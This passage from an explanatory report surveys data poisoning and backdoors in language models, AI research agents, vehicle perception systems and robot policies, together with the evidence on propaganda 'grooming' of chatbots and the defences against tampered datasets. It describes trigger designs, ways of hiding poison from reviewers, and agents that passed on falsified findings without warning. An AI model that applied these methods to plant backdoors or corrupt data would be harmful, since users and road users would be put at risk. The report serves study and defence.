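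To see whether such claims would affect a model, the team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing small amounts of planted praise, such as passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured name. The results suggest that the number of poisoned tokens matters here too. By the paper's ratios, a 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted by 9.5 percentage points. A 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 shifted by 11.1 points, although its training data had eleven times as much clean text. Other pairs of models match less closely.

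### Poisoned data that AI agents find for themselves

An attacker may not need to reach a training set. AI research agents, programs that carry out studies on their own, now search the web for datasets and analyse them. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tests what happens if someone alters a public dataset to support a false conclusion and uploads the altered version to a data-sharing site. This differs from data poisoning in the usual sense because nobody retrains the model, although the attacker uses public data in much the same way.

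The team prepared altered datasets on five topics, including fertility in Europe, hiring discrimination and the safety of autonomous vehicles. For each topic they made one version that contradicted the original finding and another that exaggerated it. They hosted the files privately but made them look public to the agents. They prompted the agents to research a topic without mentioning a dataset. Across 450 runs with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the agents retrieved the altered data 84% of the time. In almost half of all runs, the final report presented the false finding without any warning. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs.

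Google's agent was fooled in 62% of runs, Anthropic's in 55% and OpenAI's in 31%. The rate ranged by topic from 36% for autonomous vehicles to 69% for the effect of generative AI on motivation. Some agents that found both versions of a dataset questioned the original and accepted the altered one. In a follow-up experiment, an agent that checked each dataset's provenance never fully accepted the false finding.

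Gyevnár and colleagues describe the scenario as "so far unobserved". Its success would depend heavily on search, because an agent can use an attacker's file only if the file appears in the results.

### Why the threat may be overstated

Anthropic, whose researchers helped run the 250-document study, argues that the result is more useful to defenders than to attackers. It says the main obstacle for attackers was already getting a particular document into a training set, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. The work on expired domains and comment sections weakens the argument about access, but defenders who do inspect their data and models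 still have the advantage of moving last.

It is also unclear whether the poison would survive the rest of training. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's output from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. One earlier study suggested that backdoors that trigger gibberish output persist through fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors last longer in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining.

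Planted opinions mostly faded after fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' tests. Before fine-tuning, the heaviest dose of poison raised the largest model's preference for the favoured name from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the poisoned model's preference was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the unpoisoned one. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far larger, so if this trend continues, a campaign to change a brand's reputation through comments would have little effect on the finished model. The result is weaker evidence about backdoors, because ordinary fine-tuning data never contains the trigger and so does little to make the model unlearn it.

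Average success rates can also hide wide variation between attacks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that make a classifier mislabel one picture without adding a trigger to it. They took 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make the classifier put each one in each of the nine other categories, for 900 attacks in total. They ran each attack eight times, with the attacker controlling 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight runs and 17% succeeded in less than 40% of them.

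The hardest pictures to poison were those that a clean model classified correctly throughout its training. For some categories, the success rate on these pictures fell to 47%, against 94% for pictures that were difficult to classify. When a model's predictions shift between two labels, a small change is enough to make it choose the wrong one. The attacker in the experiment also knew everything about the clean data, the model's design and the training method, and Xu and colleagues note that attackers who have to guess do much worse. These findings are more reassuring about clear pictures of common objects than about unusual cases, and an attacker who can choose the target will choose an easy one.

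### Known incidents and the Pravda network

Most of the evidence so far comes from demonstrations, and lists of real-world attacks sometimes include them. Of the four prominent cases Hershkovitz gives, two are research. Carlini and colleagues studied LAION and Wikipedia without altering either, and a 2018 study used data on the blood thinner warfarin. A third case, the Microsoft chatbot Tay, did not involve a public dataset, since users changed its behaviour in 2016 by talking to it.

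Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that someone had already used expired domains to poison data. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator who had replaced the pictures with advertisements. The search could not show whether anyone had tried the other poisoning methods.

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and that the model's developers removed the network's domains from their training data. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at over 3.6 million articles. The American Sunlight Project,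 a US group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for human readers that it concluded they were probably meant for machines. Its researchers explain the tactic, which the group named "LLM grooming", in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Evidence of intent is stronger for a separate Russian operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. The plans included reference websites built so that developers would scrape them into AI datasets, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The quotas don't show whether the operation worked.

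Measurements of the effect differ, mainly because the researchers asked different questions. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, criticised that audit for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Its own test ran 13 prompts several times on four chatbots from two cities. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network.

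Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about stories that mainstream media had not covered. The research note therefore attributes them to "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable pages, rather than to successful grooming. It used only 13 prompts on a single day. Both explanations can also be true, since a propagandist can create a void by inventing a story that nobody else covers.

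Later audits fit the same pattern. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics with little mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Exposure to these sources did not rise before the vote, and the study attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

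These audits mostly measure live web search. An assistant that cites a Pravda page has found it with a search engine, so the citation tells us nothing about what the model learned in training. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* has the same limitation. It estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union, based on survey data on chatbot use multiplied by search trends and other rough estimates. The propaganda may well be in training sets too, but the network mostly copies other people's articles, and deduplication would remove many of the copies.

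### What would show that someone had sabotaged a model

The best evidence that a government's text has changed models through their training data comes from China, and it does not involve poisoning. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public dataset derived from Common Crawl, closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. CulturaX contained about 41 times as many of these documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would have missed most of them.

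Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that their training data included it. The team then gave Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, additional training on 6,400 scripted articles. When asked in Chinese about China's politics, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but smaller effect. Commercial models also gave answers more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

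Waight and colleagues say that no single step in their chain of evidence is decisive, and that the influence so far was probably unintentional. An accusation of sabotage would need a similar chain and proof of intent. Investigators would first have to reproduce the suspicious behaviour with web search turned off, to rule out a page the assistant had just read as the cause. For a backdoor, they would also have to find the trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to contain.

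They would then need to find matching documents in the model's training data. Outsiders could do this for an open model such as Olmo 3, but for most commercial models only the developer has the records. Finding a backdoor would not prove that it came from public data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training procedure and hands the victim a finished model. A company that builds on a downloaded model could have inherited a backdoor this way.

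A developer can test whether suspect documents caused a behaviour by training two copies of a model, one with the documents and one without. If only the first shows the behaviour, the documents are responsible. This would be expensive for a large model, though the 250-document result suggests that a smaller one might show the same effect. The same experiment could settle much of the dispute about the Pravda network. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's domains before training, so they could train a small second model with the articles left in and ask both models about stories that appear only in those articles.

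Intent is harder to establish. Lautman reports that a Ukrainian software engineer found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all drew occupied Crimea as Russian, partly because Natural Earth, a widely used public map dataset, lists it that way. Lautman treats this as part of Russia's campaign, but a mapmaker who decided to show which country controls a territory would have produced the same entry. To establish intent, investigators would need the dataset's edit history, or documents like the leaked Russian plans that they could match to specific pages in a training set.

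## Poisoned training data in vehicle vision systems

Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use trained models to detect signs, lanes and other vehicles. A hidden behaviour in one of these models could do more damage than a false sentence from a chatbot. Researchers have planted such behaviours in models for most driving tasks, but have nearly always tested them on recorded data rather than in a moving car.

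### The 2017 stop-sign experiment

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the best-known demonstration in *BadNets*. They used 8,612 photographs of American road signs, each labeled with the sign's position and type: stop, speed limit or warning. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted an image about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They trained a separate model for each of three images: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower.

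Training pushes a model to fit every picture it receives. The ordinary stop signs kept their correct labels, so the model still had to recognise them. Only the sticker distinguished the altered signs, so the model could fit both kinds by learning an exception for signs with a sticker. Gu and colleagues found traces of such an exception in a related model that they had trained to misread any sign with the yellow square. In that model's last layer for detecting visual features, three groups of artificial neurons became active only when the square was in the picture.

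A model trained on clean data classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly. Three backdoored models, each trained to respond to a different sticker, scored 89.3% (yellow square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower) on clean signs. Each misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing its sticker as speed-limit signs. Researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and a backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

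Poisoning also lowered accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, which the averages do not show. It fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the model with the yellow square and to 76.3% in the one with the bomb. A developer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed, though low accuracy on one type can have many causes other than poisoning.

This scenario includes model poisoning because the attacker trains the model for the customer and can change more than the data. Later studies are closer to the case of an attacker who can only alter a public dataset.

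### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor

In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues added a small yellow patch to 5% of the training pictures in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, whatever sign they showed, and relabelled those pictures "100 km/h". They then tested the trained model on 12,630 signs, first without the patch and then with a patch on every sign.

| Test | Model trained on clean data | Model trained on poisoned data |
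|---|---|---|
| Signs without a patch, read correctly | 97.14% | 97.08% |
| Signs with a patch, read as "100 km/h" | 3.31% | 99.03% |
| Signs with a patch, read correctly | 89.65% | 4.31% |

Developers normally run only the test in the first row, where the poisoned model misread about eight more signs than the clean one. That difference is smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. In the same study, accuracy on clean signs was 95.1% when the team poisoned 10% of the pictures and 96.3% when they poisoned 20%.

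The clean model still read most of the patched signs correctly, so a test using signs with stickers could distinguish it from the backdoored model if the test included the sticker that triggers the backdoor. When the team put real stickers on real signs, the yellow one triggered the backdoor in varied light and from varied angles, while pink and green ones had no effect.

A reviewer who looked through the poisoned pictures could miss the patch. Vision systems usually shrink a picture before the model processes it. Here a program reduced each picture from 800 × 800 pixels to 64 × 64 by keeping one pixel from each small area, so the model received only 0.64% of the original pixels. The team altered only pixels that the program would keep, so the pictures looked normal at full size and the patch appeared after shrinking. The attack depends on knowing which shrinking method and picture sizes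 the developer uses.

The reviewer might still question a stop sign labeled "100 km/h", so in a second version the team left all labels correct and hid a green patch only in pictures of the target sign. The model learned to associate the patch with that sign and applied the association to other signs. It classified 93% of patched test signs as the target sign when 30% of that sign's training pictures (about 1% of the whole training set) contained the patch, but only 23% when 5% of them did.

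### Poisoning that ruins a model outright

A saboteur who wants a model to fail doesn't need a trigger. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, added a faint pattern to every training picture, with a different pattern for each type of sign. They calculated the patterns so that a model could predict the training labels from them alone. The model then learned little about the signs themselves, and pictures from a car's camera don't contain the patterns.

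On the German benchmark, the strongest patterns, which are slightly visible, cut accuracy on clean pictures from 99.90% to 10.6%. Patterns that people could barely see cut it to 52.10%. The team then trained on versions of the poisoned pictures with the colour removed, the brightness and hue shifted, or the colours inverted. These changes disrupted the patterns more than the signs, and accuracy recovered to 96.05%.

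An attacker must alter nearly every picture for this to work. When the team poisoned 95% of the training set, accuracy stayed above 90%, because the remaining clean pictures, roughly 1,570, were enough to teach the model what the signs look like. Altering that many is feasible for someone who controls the whole dataset or a popular copy of it, but not for someone who contributes a few pictures.

Developers would also discover this kind of damage quickly, since the model would fail the first time they tried it on pictures from their own cars. The model would probably still score well if they tested it only on pictures held out from the same poisoned dataset, because those pictures would contain the same patterns. Degradation therefore wastes a careful developer's time and money, whereas a model with a hidden trigger can pass its tests and go into a product.

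### Lane markings and laser scanners

Lane detection feeds directly into steering. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose two triggers that look natural on a road, a traffic cone and a patch of mud. They used an image generator to add a trigger to 10% of the training pictures, at the spot where it would most influence the lane detector. They then altered the labels so that the lanes disappeared, rotated by 9 degrees or moved 60 pixels sideways. With mud as the trigger, one detector's accuracy on clean pictures of mostly urban traffic fell from 75.0% to 74.2%, and the sideways attack had a success rate of 74.2%.

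The team then placed two kinds of real cone on closed roads in four locations and took 100 pictures by day and night. The sideways attack succeeded 57% of the time. The rate was 45% after the team digitally added rain to the pictures, 48% with blur and 49% with obstructions. Liao and colleagues count success as the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the false position, so the 57% is not the share of cars that would leave their lane. The test used still pictures, and the attacker had the original training data and knew which detector the victim would use.

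LiDAR scanners measure distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues consider an attacker who alters a small part of a public LiDAR dataset and republishes it. They trained detectors on a poisoned version of KITTI, in which some cars had a simulated reflective plate on the back and a box label that was much too small. The physical trigger, which cost less than $10, was an 8-by-12-inch metal plate painted with titanium dioxide, a common white pigment that scatters laser light well, and disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign.

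The researchers tested the plate on about 500 of their own outdoor recordings, and the attack success rate was 90% to 94% on three LiDAR detectors. For this attack, the success rate measures how much the boxes around the cars shrank. In a variant meant to make the car disappear, about 95% of the boxes vanished from one detector's output. Versions on ordinary paper scored around 50%, so the reflective paint accounts for much but not all of the effect.

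*Mirage* (2026) describes a LiDAR backdoor that leaves every label unchanged, so a search for wrong labels won't find it, as with the green patch on road signs. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) deals with segmentation models, which assign each pixel to a category such as road or vehicle. It suggests places where an attacker might put a printed trigger, such as the back of a parked car or the road surface, but these are hypothetical scenarios that were not tested on the road.

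### Models that predict or describe the road

Some newer driving systems include a world model, which takes a few frames of video and predicts the next ones. A second model then plans the car's path from the prediction. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned the world model. They took eight-frame clips of ordinary driving, inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames, and left the last four unchanged, with no rider. From these clips, which made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the model learned to predict that such riders vanish. The team did not alter any of the data on how the car should steer.

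| Model and scene | Rider missing from predicted video | Unsafe plan to keep going | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Poisoned model, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Poisoned model, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Poisoned model, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The last two rows may reassure a manufacturer slightly, because a backdoor that reacts to look-alikes is easier to find by accident. Standard measures of video quality and planning accuracy on clean scenes did not get worse. Shuai and colleagues tested one system with only a front camera and did not measure collisions. The planner produced a path for each clip, but no car followed it. In a moving car, the model would keep receiving new frames as the rider approached, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would correct itself in time.

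Researchers have also recently begun applying vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, to driving. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined two triggers, graffiti on a wall and a question in a language other than the usual English. Across poisoning rates from 2.5% to 10%, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on the larger of two models. The change of language was responsible for nearly all of this, since the foreign-language question alone succeeded 95% of the time and the graffiti alone 12%. An attacker on the street could easily paint a wall but has no obvious way to change the language in which a car's software poses its questions. The reported success rates for individual settings are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a test of only about 20 triggered cases.

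In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to delay a car's response. They overlaid faint reflections, such as a bicycle or a bus, on 10% of the training pictures and put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer. The success rate ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the reflection, the passage and the model. In one case, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. If a model wrote 50 words a second, the extra words would take about a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres. The delay matters only if the car waits for the answer before it brakes, which designers have good reason to avoid.

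### Robots trained on shared recordings

Robotics is the clearest example of developers training directly on contributions from strangers. Hobbyists and laboratories upload recordings of robot arms at work to shared collections, which others use to train models that turn camera pictures and a spoken or written command into movement. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained one such model to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. They used 320 clean recordings and added either one or three poisoned ones, in which the command began with "!Imperio" and the arm moved to a fixed position and stayed there.

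Without the trigger word, the robot completed the task about half the time, regardless of how many poisoned recordings the team had added. With the word in the command, it succeeded in 6.7% of attempts after one poisoned recording and never after three. The word also lowered the unpoisoned robot's success rate to 27.8%, so the single poisoned recording caused only part of the drop from 50% to 6.7%. After three poisoned recordings, the arm moved to the fixed position as intended, which the word's effect on the unpoisoned robot would not explain.

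The largest shared collection that the study describes held 22,900 recordings. Bühler and Schutera calculate that an attacker who needed the same 1% share would have to contribute about 230 recordings. If the number needed stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, far fewer would be enough. Nobody has tested this at scale on robots. The experiment covered only one task, one robot and one trigger.

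### How poisoned data could reach a production car

A manufacturer that never downloads a public road dataset may still fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained on one. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. They took a backdoored model for American signs, kept the layers that detect visual features, and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than a model retrained from a clean original. On signs with the yellow square that triggers the backdoor, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean model.

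The team strengthened the effect by amplifying the neurons that responded to the square. When it amplified them twentyfold, accuracy was 68.3% without the square and 45.1% with it. This requires access to the model itself, so an attacker who uploads a tampered model can do it, but one who only tampers with a dataset cannot.

Outside labelling firms give attackers a second way to poison training data. Carmakers pay these firms to mark vehicles, pedestrians and lanes in their recordings. An employee can change the labels but usually not the recordings, so the trigger would have to be something already in them, such as a particular sticker or an unusual paint colour. In the sign, lane and LiDAR experiments above, the researchers added the triggers themselves, so the results are limited evidence of how well this attack would work. Protecting public datasets would not prevent it, because the recordings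 are private.

Poisoned data would reach a car most directly if a manufacturer or supplier trained its own model on an open dataset. Licensing makes this less likely than the academic papers imply. The standard terms of KITTI, the Waymo Open Dataset and nuScenes (the street scenes used in the delivery-rider experiment) all exclude commercial use. A poisoned public dataset would more plausibly reach a car through a research model that a supplier adapts, and the supplier's customer might never learn what data the model was trained on. Manufacturers don't publish such details, so outsiders can't tell how common this is.

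### Between a misread picture and a crash

Manufacturers have several defences that the laboratory experiments leave out. Their own fleets supply recordings that no outsider has handled, and retraining on these can weaken a backdoor inherited from elsewhere, though it may not remove it. When Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 passes, the success rate of the sideways attack fell only from 74% to 64%. In the Swedish experiment, the backdoor became a general loss of accuracy, which is much less useful to an attacker who wants a car to run a particular stop sign.

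Using several sensors helps if the system interprets each one's data separately, because radar can then detect a car that a camera model misses. Many systems instead combine the sensors' data in one model, which a single poisoned dataset can corrupt. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested a model that used both camera and LiDAR data, and poisoned only the LiDAR data. The attack's score was 95.91%, higher than on any of the detectors that used LiDAR alone. The model had evidently learned to shrink the box when the plate's reflection appeared, even though the camera clearly showed a whole car. Extra sensors are also of limited use for reading signs, because radar can't read the number on a speed-limit sign.

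A stored map can help when a poisoned vision system misreads a sign. If the map has a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even when its vision system classifies the sign as a speed limit. This works best for robotaxis that operate in an area their company has mapped in detail, and less well for temporary signs, roadworks and cars that drive anywhere.

Cars also track objects over many frames, so one misread frame rarely matters. The protection depends on how often the trigger works. Suppose that a car takes 15 frames of a sign and uses the majority reading, and that errors in different frames are independent. If the trigger fools the model in 40% of frames, the majority is wrong 21% of the time, and at 60% of frames it is wrong 79% of the time. A backdoor as reliable as the yellow patch on German signs would nearly always produce a wrong majority. Real errors are less independent because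 the light and the sticker change little from one frame to the next, so voting helps less against a weak trigger.

Even a wrong decision doesn't always cause an accident. If a car misses a stop sign, the junction may be empty, the car's emergency braking may react to cross traffic, or the driver may step in. None of the driving experiments included these later stages, so their success rates are upper limits on the chance of a crash, which is much smaller.

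Someone who wants one car to misread one sign has little reason to spend months poisoning a dataset, because it is easier to attack the finished model with an evasion attack. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews such attacks, including one in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the model read it as 80. Poisoning lets the attacker choose the trigger, which can be as ordinary as a sticker, and could affect every vehicle that runs the same model. That would suit a government or a well-funded criminal group better than a vandal.

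Large-scale sabotage through a public road dataset is therefore unlikely at present, mainly because an attacker would have to get past private data, separate sensors and maps without being able to test the attack against them. These arguments are weaker for cheaper systems that rely on one camera and a model bought from a supplier.

### What vehicle rules ask of training data

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. The European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not. To get a vehicle approved, a manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and use on the road. The manufacturer must identify and reduce risks, show how it manages risks from suppliers, watch for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year.

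The regulation sets no specific requirements for training data. Its annex of example threats includes parts or supplies compromised to attack a vehicle, which would cover a backdoored model from a supplier. A manufacturer could therefore treat data poisoning as one of the risks it must manage, but inspectors have no list of dataset checks to enforce.

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers safety-related AI in road vehicles. Under this specification, developers should set requirements for their datasets, check that the data meets them, and keep managing the data after the vehicle is on sale. They should consider, for example, whether the data is correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the car will drive. These checks would help catch accidental gaps, such as too few snow-covered signs. They are less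 suited to catching deliberate tampering, because a dataset with a few hundred doctored pictures can still be almost entirely correct and representative. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

### Known cases and a test on the road

Nobody has publicly documented a production vehicle that misbehaved because of poisoned training data. Gupta and Passerone cite fatal accidents involving a Tesla in Florida and an Uber test car in Arizona as evidence that vision systems can fail, but not as cases of poisoning. The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence of safety, because after a crash investigators would see only that the car had misread a sign with a sticker on it, which evasion or an ordinary error would also explain. To identify poisoning, they would need a second copy of the model trained without the suspect data, as with a language model. They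 could then show both copies the recording with and without the sticker.

A manufacturer and a safety regulator could test the threat without waiting for a crash. One team would plant a trigger in a copy of a public dataset or in a pretrained model, at doses an outsider could realistically achieve. A second team, which did not know the trigger, would put the material through the company's normal process, including its usual data checks, fleet recordings and approval tests. It would also build the same software from clean material for comparison.

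Test drivers would then take both versions around a closed track, past signs with the trigger sticker, signs with a sticker of another colour, and plain signs. Researchers should count missed stops and lane departures with all the car's sensors, maps and emergency systems running. If the poisoned version missed stops only at signs with the trigger sticker, the poisoning would be a real danger in that manufacturer's cars. If the sign model misread the sign but the car still stopped, the other systems would have prevented the failure, and researchers could switch them off one at a time to find out which one made the car stop.

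If a car drives past the trigger 300 times without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 1%. That would still be too high for a sticker that an attacker could put on thousands of signs. Showing a lower rate would take many more runs, probably in simulation once track results had shown that the simulator was accurate.

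## What technical safeguards can and cannot verify

A dataset can be checked for tampering or AI-written material at several points between its collection and the release of a model trained on it. Most checks establish something narrow, such as that a file has not changed since a certain day, but not whether its contents were sound to begin with. Some checks are possible only for the organisation that keeps the dataset, and others only for the developer who uses it.

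### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function is a program that turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. In the simplest use, described in *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025), a repository computes each scan's hash at upload and recomputes it later. A mismatch shows that the file has changed.

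A matching hash shows that a user has downloaded the same image the dataset's maintainer collected, but not that the image is safe. Suppose the maintainer publishes a list of image URLs with a hash of each image as collected. If an attacker later buys an expired domain and puts up a different image, its hash won't match, and the user's download program will discard it. The program will also discard a harmless image that a site's owner has shrunk to make the page load faster. But an image that was already doctored when the maintainer collected it will match its hash and enter the training set.

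Storing a 32-byte hash for each of the 5.5 billion images in Re-LAION-5B takes about 176 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The larger problem is that hash checks reject harmless data. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, from a 2018 download. When they revisited the links in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably changed for innocent reasons. If an attacker had controlled 0.01% of the list, or 330 images, the check would have discarded more than 5,000 harmless images for every poisoned one.

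A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it encodes only an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large open image collection, used one to find duplicates and removed more than 21 million images. The hash could match copies that had been resized or mildly compressed, but not those that had been flipped, cropped or colour-shifted. It also made false matches, grouping a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug because each was a small object on a plain background. This tolerance makes perceptual hashes a poor defence against sabotage, and Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

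Users also have to check the hashes. When Carlini and colleagues began their work, only two of the image lists they studied, both of faces, came with cryptographic hashes. For each of these, they found that only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify the hashes.

An intruder on the keeper's server could replace both the list and its hashes. To guard against this, the keeper can sign the release with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature shows that the holder of the key approved this exact version, so it is only as reliable as the keeper's security. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites an attack earlier in 2026 on LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software. The attackers compromised the system that built its releases, so the doctored version carried valid signatures.

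### Provenance records and dated archives

A provenance record is most useful once something has gone wrong. A dataset maintainer who learns that a website was hostile can use the record to find every item from that site and every later version of the dataset that contains those items. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that web sources can change without notice, so a record that omits the state of the source at the time of collection can't be completed later.

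The trail from raw data to finished model is hardest to verify at the training step. Anyone with the raw data and the code can rerun a fixed filtering step and compare hashes of the result. But two runs of the same training procedure produce different parameters, because small variations in rounding and in the order of calculations build up over millions of steps. A model's hash therefore identifies the file but does not show how the developer made it. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest rerunning every repeatable step, so that users have to take only the training on trust.

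The date of web data can be enough to screen for AI contamination. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that the share containing AI-generated or AI-edited text was close to zero before 2022 and about 24% in August 2026. This is more than twice the Pew Research Center's estimate of 10%, probably because Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that detectors miss and excluded pages with very little text.

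A page that a crawler saved in 2020 can't contain ChatGPT's output, even if a detector flags it as AI-generated. The date must come from the crawler, because a publisher can print any date on a page. Old archives aren't necessarily accurate, and they may contain propaganda or deliberately poisoned text.

### Timing, agreement and deduplication

Carlini and colleagues estimated the effects of two changes they proposed to Wikipedia's dumps. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, and a bad edit that lasted that long would have about a one-in-ten chance of being online when its article was copied, which would protect 89.5% of articles. The second is to hold each dump for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections. About 50% of reversions happen within 5 minutes and 90% within a day, so this would leave a fifth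 as much vandalism in the dump as a 5-minute hold.

Neither change discards any data, and the main drawback is a day's delay. Both depend on somebody noticing the bad edit. An attacker could target articles that few people watch or a language with few moderators, or could make an edit that looks correct to a human reader. Common Crawl can't use this defence, since no community of editors reviews the web.

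For crawled data, Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would have to control many sites. The rule would also discard much of the rare material, such as a photograph of a rare beetle that only one museum has published. A group of sites that republish one another's articles, as the Pravda network does, could pass the test easily.

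Deduplication reduces many copies of a document to one. This limits what an attacker gains from repetition, but it leaves one poisoned copy in place and does nothing about poisoned documents that all differ. It also misses some duplicates. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of medical scans, checked 5,000 image pairs by hand. Of the pairs its perceptual hash had marked as duplicates, 99% were duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs it had marked as different.

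### Watermarks

A company can build a hidden signal, or watermark, into everything its model generates. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model is nudged towards one half. About half the words in ordinary writing come from the favoured half. If 60% of a watermarked model's words do, a 1,000-word article will contain about 600 favoured words instead of 500, which would almost never happen by chance. A 50-word comment will contain about 30 instead of 25, and ordinary writing of that length has at least 30 about one time in ten.

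A strong watermark in a long text is good evidence that a particular company's model wrote it, so a developer can discard such text and lose very little human writing. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because other companies might not use watermarks, anyone running a downloaded model can leave them out, and heavy rewriting can remove them.

Image watermarks involve the same trade-off as image lists. *PP-Mark* (2026) describes a system that issues a publicly checkable receipt tied to an image's exact pixels by a SHA-256 hash. Even a harmless edit invalidates the receipt, though edited copies can still be screened with a looser score. The paper rejects a perceptual hash for the receipt because two different images could share one.

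### How much human writing a detector discards

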